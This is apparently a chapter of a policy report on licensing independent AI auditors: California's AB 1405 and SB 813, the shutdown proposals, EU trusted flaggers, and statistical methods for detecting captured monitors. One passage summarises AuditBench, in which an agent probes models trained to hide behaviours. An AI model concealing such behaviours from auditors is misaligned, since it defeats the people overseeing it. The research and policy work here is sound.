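California has gone furthest towards such a system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026; CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

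### Joining the register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor tells the agency which laws it audits under, what certifications it holds and which standards it follows. It also pays an annual fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency then publishes the information and gives the auditor a number to display in its advertising. The law doesn't require the agency to check whether a new auditor is competent.

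Much of what monitors now do probably falls outside the definition. A laboratory that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon isn't necessarily checking a control that state law requires, and neither is a newspaper that tests a chatbot for an article. This helps outside monitors, because a developer could otherwise try to silence an unwelcome tester by reporting it as unregistered.

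Covered audits could, however, check whether a developer keeps its safety promises, a job that none of OpenAI's four assessors has. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and an audit of the controls behind that framework would check their compliance.

### What the report contains and who reads it

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must include:

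- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documents needed to support them
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covered them
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in its evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

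The fifth item would require an auditor to record the kind of limits Apollo Research complained about at OpenAI. But the report goes to the inspected company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, so a court or an investigator might obtain them later.

An IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its methods and any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to include any faults the IVO found. If the IVO redacts anything, it must describe what it removed and why, so far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

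### Admission to the higher tier

To become an IVO, an auditor must submit its qualifications and the tests and measurements it proposes to use. The law requires the agency to write the criteria and to consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical skill, manages its conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

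The people who help write the criteria will have a lot of influence over which monitors get a licence. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It lists unions, consumer bodies and civil society organisations only among the parties that the agency should consult "as appropriate", so most affected groups have no guaranteed place in the working groups.

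Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so California has created a supply of approved monitors but no demand for them. Illinois, by contrast, will require the largest developers to buy audits starting in 2028, but lets them choose the auditor.

### Conflicts of interest and the 12-month bar

AB 1405 has the more detailed conflict rules. An auditor must turn down an audit if money, other business, a job or any "other interest or relationship" would likely compromise its independence. It also may not evaluate its own work for the company. Under these rules, Accenture would have difficulty auditing Anthropic because the two firms run a joint sales business. Goodfire could not audit a repair it had helped OpenAI make.

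The 12-month employment bar applies to individuals. An auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a material part in the matter under audit. An engineer who left a developer's security team in March 2029 could not audit its security until March 2030. The auditor that hired her could still audit it with other staff, and she might be able to work on an audit of something else.

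An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but she can apply the day after it ends. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made her wait 12 months, but the legislature dropped that rule. An auditor who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient, whereas a former employee working as an auditor might be lenient out of loyalty or harsh out of resentment. A planner who can have only one rule should probably choose the 12-month wait over the bar on former employees.

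Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

### Removing a monitor

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor can't punish its employees for doing so. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can strike the auditor off the register and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency must write separate suspension and termination procedures for IVOs. These must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence.

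Removing an auditor will depend heavily on complaints, because neither law has officials repeat any of the auditor's work. The company will complain if an auditor is too harsh, but nobody may complain if the auditor is too lenient, since the company is the only certain reader of the report and has no reason to object. Complaints about leniency are most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, which makes the clause protecting them one of the more important in AB 1405.

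### What an audit is worth in court

In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm finds the phrase's exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered developers much more. They would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models and withdraw certification. At first, certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

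Suppose a certified model gives a patient dangerous advice about her medicine, and she sues the developer. Under the first draft, the developer could have defeated her claim by producing the certificate. Under the later draft, she would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Under the law as enacted, the court considers the audit along with the rest of the evidence.

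The weaker rule is better for injured people, especially while nobody knows how reliable the verifiers will be. But it gives developers less reason to buy an audit. It may even discourage them from buying one, because a report listing a fault they never fixed would help anyone suing them.

### The executive order and the November proposals

Newsom's order of 18 September sped up both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria and procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. Mondaq's article gives two dates for the register: 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines and 1 May in another passage. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom as saying he was moving oversight of auditors forward "by a full year", which fits the December date better.

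The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the ideas included requiring frontier developers to let an IVO onto their premises for regular audits, and having IVOs verify the safety documents that developers file with the state. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who has long argued for licensed private regulators.

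The resulting recommendations, published in November, would make a voluntary scheme compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would fix the main weakness of AB 1405, though regulators would still have to decide what to tell the public.

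CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This might help because, as Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October, auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they can keep working with them.

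The panel suggested funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This could discourage audits, because the companies that bought the most thorough inspections would pay the most. With a 10% surcharge, a developer that spent $20 million on audits would owe $2 million, while one that spent $5 million would owe $500,000. A levy on AI development spending would raise the money without discouraging audits.

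None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Congress, Connecticut and the developers' own plan

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a national framework for private verifiers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI supported the bill. It had not become law by late November. A new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027 (National Law Review, *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*). If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

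Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's AI law, dates from May 2026. Under a pilot that begins on 1 July 2027, the state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five outside verifiers, according to the law firm Freshfields. The low limit lets officials watch each verifier closely, but it also shields those approved from competition, and officials may hesitate to remove one if that would leave only four.

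Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed it in July, with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body, funded by its members, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

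FINRA is an industry body with real power, but much of that power comes from the state. Federal law in effect requires most brokers to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. If AI developers founded a similar body but were free to leave it, expulsion would not carry the same threat, and no regulator would supervise the body. It could also write standards that suited its founders and burdened smaller competitors. It might still be useful for agreeing on common tests, since the developers know their own systems best.

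### The case for competing verifiers

In 2023, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the most developed version of private licensing, which they call regulatory markets. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must choose one and obey its rules. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that falls short.

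The argument is that elected governments have the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they seldom have the staff to test a frontier model, and their rules take years to change. Private regulators can pay for scarce experts and revise a test within weeks. Andrew Freedman of Fathom adds that independent verifiers could separate factual questions from political fights over how to respond.

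Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed something similar, with protection from some lawsuits as the reward for certification. The federal government had begun deciding which models companies could release widely, and Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that nobody knew the requirements for approval. He thought officials without a standard would refuse every request. By contrast, competing verifiers with published criteria would at least tell a developer what it had to do.

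### Why competition may reward leniency

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that verifiers would compete on speed and cost at the expense of safety. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. If one agency refused a bank a top grade, the bank could try another. The government had approved these agencies too, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, while losing customers would have hurt them immediately. He adds that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

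Competition can cause this problem even when every verifier is honest. Suppose a developer has a doubtful model, and each verifier has a 30% chance of judging it safe. If the state assigns one verifier, the model's chance of passing is 30%. If the developer can try up to five and use the first favourable verdict, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, assuming their judgements are independent. Real verifiers would agree more often because they would look at much of the same evidence, but the developer would still gain from shopping around.

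Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge verifiers by their results. This works for harms that happen often. If chatbots overseen by one verifier gave dangerous medical advice twice as often as those overseen by another, officials would notice within months. It works much less well for rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier and a careful one could both have perfect records for ten years.

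A licence can be designed to meet both Ball's complaint about arbitrary officials and Scholl's about lenient verifiers. The state should publish the licensing criteria, which deals with Ball's complaint. Developers could choose among licensed verifiers for low-risk products, but the state should assign the verifier for the most dangerous abilities. When developers choose, they should have to disclose every verifier they approached, so that a buyer or a court can see whether others refused before one approved. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would largely stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but whoever controlled the body could both cut off a monitor's funding and revoke its accreditation.

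### Europe's trusted flaggers

The European Union already licenses specialised private monitors, although they watch online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, not AI developers. Article 22 of its Digital Services Act calls them trusted flaggers. An organisation such as a child-protection hotline applies to the regulator in its own country and must show that it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and reports carefully, accurately and objectively. Approval in one country counts throughout the EU.

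When a trusted flagger reports a post, the platform must deal with the notice ahead of ordinary ones and without undue delay, but it still decides whether the post is illegal. Each flagger publishes a yearly report on how many notices it sent, which platforms received them, what kinds of content they covered, and what the platforms did.

By late 2025 national regulators had approved several dozen trusted flaggers. They included child-safety hotlines, consumer organisations, groups that fight online hatred, and bodies that look for fraud or counterfeit goods. Many represent people with a direct stake. Denmark's Rights Alliance and Finland's anti-piracy centre act for copyright owners, as does an Austrian society that collects royalties for musicians and record companies. Austria's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, and Germany's main retail association are also trusted flaggers.

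This is deliberate, as the Act's preamble encourages industry associations that represent their members' interests to apply. A record company's agent knows which songs its clients own. Because the platform can check each notice before acting on it, a biased flagger can waste the platform's time but can't take down a post by itself.

If a platform believes that a flagger has sent many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it tells the regulator. The regulator can open an investigation, which suspends the flagger's status until it ends, and can then revoke the status. This protects platforms from careless or malicious accusations. It also lets a company start the process that suspends its own monitor, so a regulator needs to scrutinise a complaint made just after an embarrassing report.

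The system has no equivalent check on failures to flag. Suppose a publishers' association flags 1,000 pirated books a month on one platform, then signs a licence with the platform's owner and flags only ten a month. If all ten notices are correct, its accuracy is perfect. The yearly report would show the fall, but nobody has a duty to ask about it. The licence might count as a loss of independence from the platform because it brings the association money, but a deal that brought its members some other favour might not.

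### Whether the conflict rules cover affected groups

The table compares how each set of rules treats a monitor's ties to the companies and to people with a stake in the finding.

| Rules | Ties to the companies | Ties to affected groups |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Covered, with specific bars on recent jobs and self-review | Possibly covered by the words "other interest or relationship" |
| SB 813 | Covered, with a ban on pay that depends on results | Possibly covered by the general duty to manage conflicts |
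| EU trusted flaggers | Covered by the independence condition | Not covered, though notices must be objective |
| Evaluators' open letter of September 2026 | Covered, including ownership and other business | Not covered |

None of them mentions affected groups. The general wording of California's AB 1405 could cover a union or a publisher, but its specific rules all concern the company under audit. The 12-month bar would apply to an engineer who spent last year working on OpenAI's safeguards, but not to a lawyer who spent it suing OpenAI on behalf of a publisher.

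The difference will matter for the child safety audits in California's SB 1119. If such an audit checks compliance with state law, AB 1405's rules would apply to it. They would probably stop a charity from auditing a developer that was funding the charity's campaign. It is less clear whether they would stop a charity that was suing the developer, though the developer would certainly argue that they should.

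That argument shows the danger of general wording, which an official could use to exclude every parent and union member as an interested party, while engineers from the industry became eligible after a year. Affected groups should instead have separate rules, depending on whether they act as inspectors or complainants. An inspector should have to declare any lawsuit, licence negotiation or campaign that involves the developer, and any funder that supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget. It should stand aside from findings that could affect these interests. A complainant should have to declare the same interests but could still proceed, because somebody else will verify the complaint. Connecticut could try this cheaply by adding questions about these interests to its application form for five verifiers.

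### What can follow from a finding

A licence shows the public who may inspect a developer, but it doesn't make the developer fix anything. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The possible consequences range from publicity to a forced shutdown.

Publication is the mildest way to give a monitor's findings force, and it needs no law. Amodei used the report on the Hugging Face break-in as part of his case for slowing the industry down, but the report didn't oblige OpenAI to do anything. Publicity works best when a company is about to sign a large customer or sell shares. It has the least effect on a company whose users don't read safety reports.

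A duty to respond is a little stronger. Trusted flaggers can make a platform look at a notice promptly, and the Alaskan oil law requires industry to explain in writing why it rejected certain advice. No frontier developer has such a duty towards a private monitor. Creating one would take almost no resources, and a developer's written refusal to fix a reported fault would be useful evidence if that fault later caused harm.

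A complaint from an affected group can have quick effects where the regulator already has power to act. In January 2025 Euroconsumers, a group of European consumer organisations, complained to Italy's data protection authority about how the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled personal data. Within days the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. California's financial penalties are weaker. Each violation of SB 53 can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, less than one millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in September.

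Losing legal protection could cost a developer far more, but there is no example in AI yet because no state has granted such protection. Under the abandoned drafts of SB 813, a developer whose model lost its certificate would have faced later injury claims without that protection. The threat would have been strong only if the certificate was valuable, and a valuable certificate also gives a developer more reason to pressure the verifier. Compulsory insurance would similarly make a bad finding more expensive, by raising the developer's premium.

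Delaying a release hurts a developer immediately, because rivals may launch first. Ball reported in June 2026 that the federal government had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. In his account the pressure came from officials, so these cases show that a government can hold back a frontier model, but not that a private monitor's finding would persuade it to do so.

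An emergency shutdown is the most severe measure. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Under the November proposals, state officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

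More severe consequences should require stronger evidence, because they cost more when the finding is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault would cause $5 billion of harm if it was real, and that acting now would prevent all of it. A two-week delay costing $200 million would be worth ordering if the chance of a real fault was above 4%. A shutdown costing users and the developer $2 billion would need a chance above 40%. One monitor's suspicion might therefore justify a pause but not a shutdown.

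When a complaint can have stronger consequences, a group willing to drop it can also get more in return. A developer would pay far more to prevent a delayed release than to stop a critical article. Affected groups should therefore be free to publish and complain on their own authority, but a public body should decide on anything that stops a release or removes legal protection. Once a group has filed a complaint, the public body should be able to pursue it even if the group settles with the developer and withdraws.

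## Checking whether a monitor has been captured

A licensing authority can't remove a captured monitor until somebody notices the capture, and a single slanted report is rarely enough to reveal it. A funder, regulator or journalist can start with checks that take an afternoon, and pay for expensive ones only if the quick ones raise doubts.

### Reading the documents

Anyone checking a monitor for capture should first find out who appoints its director, who pays it and who can dismiss its staff. Some ties are easy to miss. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who join a monitor from an AI company may still own shares they can't yet sell, and a director on leave from a union may have a job to return to.

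The next step is to list every complaint the monitor has made, how each one ended, and anything the developer gave the affected group around the same time. Suppose a children's charity made 30 complaints about a developer in two years. The developer fixed 18 faults, the charity withdrew four complaints that were mistaken, and eight lapsed without explanation. If six of those eight lapsed soon after the developer paid for one of the charity's campaigns, the checker should find out whether those six faults still exist. Outsiders can't see private settlements, so a funder should make this list a condition of its grant.

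### Comparing cases and dates

A checker can also compare how a monitor treats similar faults at different developers. If a publishers' monitor reports copying only at companies that haven't paid for licences, the licences are a likely reason. But there are very few frontier developers to compare. Suppose a monitor covers five of them and its group has deals with two. It would report the fewest faults at those two by chance one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs. Two honest monitors could also disagree because they had access to different evidence.

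The timing of a group's complaints can show whether it uses them to gain leverage in bargaining, as some unions seem to do with shareholder proposals. American employers once made a similar accusation about workplace safety complaints. GAO's *Worker Protection* (2000) found that inspectors visited about 8.6% of workplaces with labour unrest each year, against 1.3% of the others. Complaints prompted 60% of the inspections at workplaces with unrest, but 22% of all inspections. Yet inspectors found at least one violation in about 62% of cases in both groups, so the extra complaints don't seem to have been baseless. GAO warned that its figures did not show causation, and dangerous conditions can also lead to a strike.

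A checker who finds a cluster of complaints should ask how many were correct and when the monitor first learned of each fault. A monitor that kept a real danger to itself for eight months, until wage talks began, has failed the public even though its complaint is true.

If doubts remain, a second inspector can repeat a random sample of the monitor's work without warning, as in the Gujarat back-checks. The sample should include cases in which the monitor found nothing wrong, because repeating only the published findings would not reveal problems the monitor left out.

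### Fake cases for medical ethics boards

The most demanding check is to plant a fault and see whether the monitor reports it. GAO did this to ethics boards that review medical experiments on people in the United States. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that GAO's investigators had invented a company, a surgical device and a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence, then sent three private boards a plan for testing the device on women. The plan was vague, and the device matched several official examples of high-risk products.

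Two boards asked for so much more evidence that the investigators gave up. A member of one board called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for minor edits and then approved the plan unanimously, describing the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It had believed a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device. A search of the FDA's online database would have cast doubt on that claim. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged credentials.

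The investigators also created a fake ethics board that used a mailbox as its office. The federal health department registered it without verifying the information, and a real company sent it a plan for a trial involving invasive surgery. Kutz reported that three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month. California's register of AI auditors could also admit a fake auditor, since it need not test anyone's competence.

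Coast IRB, the board that approved the plan, agreed to accept no new studies of FDA-regulated products and no new subjects in existing ones. About 300 studies already under way could continue, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). Two weeks later, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reported that several large customers had since left and that Coast had decided to close.

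One fake case is weak evidence for such a heavy penalty, because a board that rejected 90% of bad plans would still fail one test in ten. GAO had also picked boards that required little paperwork, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all boards would have approved the plan. CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (2009) reports that Coast discovered the hoax before the hearing and called it a breach of federal and state law. A licence or grant for an AI monitor should therefore require the monitor to consent in advance to unannounced tests.

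Testing with fake cases is not routine even in medicine. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) suggested it as one way to measure how well review boards protect people. Officials consulted experts but adopted no new method.

### A test with 40 planted faults

Testers can learn what a monitor tends to miss by planting many faults, but not by planting just one. Suppose a publishers' association runs a monitor that has promised to report whenever a model reproduces copyrighted or private text. A neutral tester plants 40 faults of equal severity in a developer's test models. In 20, a model recites the members' books, and in the other 20 it recites strangers' medical records. The monitor finds 17 of the copyright faults (85%) and nine of the privacy faults (45%).

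Fisher's exact test gives the probability that luck alone would produce such a gap. The monitor found 26 faults in total. If it was equally likely to find either type, every possible set of 26 faults from the 40 was equally likely. There are about 23.2 billion such sets, and about 217 million of them contain 17 or more copyright faults:

P = Σ C(20, *k*) × C(20, 26 − *k*) / C(40, 26), for *k* = 17 to 20, which is 0.0094

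Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this large in favour of copyright 0.94% of the time, and in either direction 1.9% of the time.

The 45% isn't shocking in itself. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* describes a trial in which a medical journal sent 607 reviewers papers that each contained nine major planted errors. The reviewers found 2.6 to 3 of the nine on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and had no evident reason to hide the rest.

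The gap between 85% and 45% doesn't prove capture either, because expertise alone could produce it. Publishers know how to recognise a stolen novel but may know little about medical records. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps in an AI agent with no group to protect. The agent investigated 56 AI models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. Using ordinary conversation, it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When the only change was to add summaries of conversations from another testing tool, it identified the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41.

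Their results also show that equally serious faults can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but did much worse on models that had learned from example conversations. Before testing a monitor, the tester should therefore have several neutral inspectors look for all 40 faults, to make sure that the two sets of 20 are about equally hard.

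Suppose that ten of every 100 monitors are captured, and that eight of those ten show a gap like the publishers'. Suppose also that 27 of the 90 honest monitors show the gap because of their expertise. Then 35 monitors show the gap, and only eight of them, or 23%, are captured.

### Telling specialisation from bias

The tester can also measure false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a low detection rate can mean that an observer is bad at telling a signal from noise, or that the observer wants stronger evidence before reporting one. They were writing about human attention, but the same problem arises with monitors.

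Suppose the tester adds 20 harmless but suspicious-looking cases in each subject, such as a passage from an out-of-copyright novel. The monitor reports a share *H* of the real faults and a share *F* of the harmless cases. Its ability is then *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and its reluctance to report is *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The table shows two imaginary monitors.

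| Monitor and subject | Faults reported | Harmless cases reported | Ability (*d′*) | Reluctance (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, copyright | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Specialist, privacy | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Partisan, copyright | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.29 | −0.39 |
| Partisan, privacy | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.16 | 0.70 |

Each monitor found 17 faults in one subject and nine in the other, privacy. The specialist is equally reluctant to report in both subjects but much worse at judging privacy. The partisan judges both about equally well but requires far stronger evidence before it reports a privacy fault. These numbers are rough. The partisan raised eight false alarms in the first subject and two in privacy, a difference that would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The harmless cases must also look enough like faults to cause some false alarms, because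 otherwise the tester can't compare false alarms between subjects.

Reluctance can depend on skill as well as bias. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) examined 5.5 million chest X-rays that hospitals had assigned to radiologists roughly at random. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, which wouldn't happen if they differed only in caution. They seemed to regard a missed case as nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnosed more patients to be safe. A monitor that was unsure about privacy but cared about it should likewise raise too many alarms, so silence on a subject it finds difficult is a little more suspicious.

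A monitor's working notes may settle the question sooner. If they describe a privacy fault that the report omits, the monitor had enough skill to find it, and the checker can ask why it left the fault out. The checker can also plant the same privacy fault at two developers, only one of which pays the publishers for a licence. If the monitor has equal access to both but keeps reporting the fault only at the one that doesn't pay, a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

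The strongest evidence of capture is a change in the monitor's results after the developer makes a concession. Suppose the developer signs a licence with the publishers, and the tester runs the test again with new faults. The monitor still finds nine privacy faults, but only eight copyright faults instead of 17. A change that large in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the licence wouldn't reduce the monitor's expertise in copyright. If the privacy score had fallen too, a loss of staff would be a likelier cause. Suppose that half of the eight captured monitors with the original gap would show this reversal, but only 2% of the 27 honest ones would. About 88% of the monitors that showed both the gap and the reversal would then be captured.

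### Why AI makes the tests harder

There are few monitors and few developers, and some monitors share advisers or funders, so it may be hard to find a back-checker with no ties to the monitor it is checking. The tests also take scarce time. If each of 80 planted cases took one person two working days, they would occupy a team of six, like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, for nearly a third of a four-month visit. A tester might have to spread the cases over several years.

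The developer has to help plant faults in its unreleased models, and it may want a particular result from the test. It could give hints to a friendly monitor or hide the faults unusually well from a hostile one. A neutral tester should therefore choose the faults and keep the list. The tester should reveal the planted faults before the monitor publishes, so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

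When the evidence is secret, a reader who notices a gap in one of Apollo's reports may not know whether Apollo or OpenAI caused it. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, according to terms that Zvi quotes. A back-checker could start with that list but would also need to see the unredacted draft, and OpenAI would have to agree to that.

Monitors also have no settled standard for a correct finding. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Two honest inspectors may therefore disagree, and a back-check can't show which is right. Planted faults have known answers, but a monitor that finds them all might still miss a kind of deception nobody thought to plant.

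Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The non-profit would be well suited to running these tests, provided developers had no say in which monitors it tested.

### What each result should trigger

| What the checker finds | What should follow |
|---|---|
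| A tie that the monitor hadn't disclosed, with no sign that it changed a finding | Disclosure, including in reports already published |
| Sound complaints that cluster around bargaining dates | Disclosure of when the monitor learned of each fault |
| Poor detection in one subject, with no sign of bias | A second monitor for that subject |
| Much greater reluctance to report faults that don't affect its group | A narrower role, in which it can complain but somebody else decides the findings |
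| A sound complaint that it dropped after a concession | A narrower role without the power to settle, while another body pursues the complaint |
| Proof that it hid findings in return for a benefit, or repeated reversals after concessions | Removal |

The FDA's first response to Coast is a good model for serious cases. A regulator could bar a suspect monitor from new assignments while a second monitor joins its current ones and rechecks old reports that found nothing wrong. This would avoid leaving a developer without a monitor.

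Nobody should remove a monitor because it failed a single statistical test. If each test has a 5% chance of failing an honest monitor by bad luck, an honest monitor that takes ten tests has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. A developer that disliked a monitor could keep asking for tests until the monitor failed one. The tester should therefore set the number of tests in advance, repeat any failed test with new faults, and let the monitor challenge the result before anybody acts on it.
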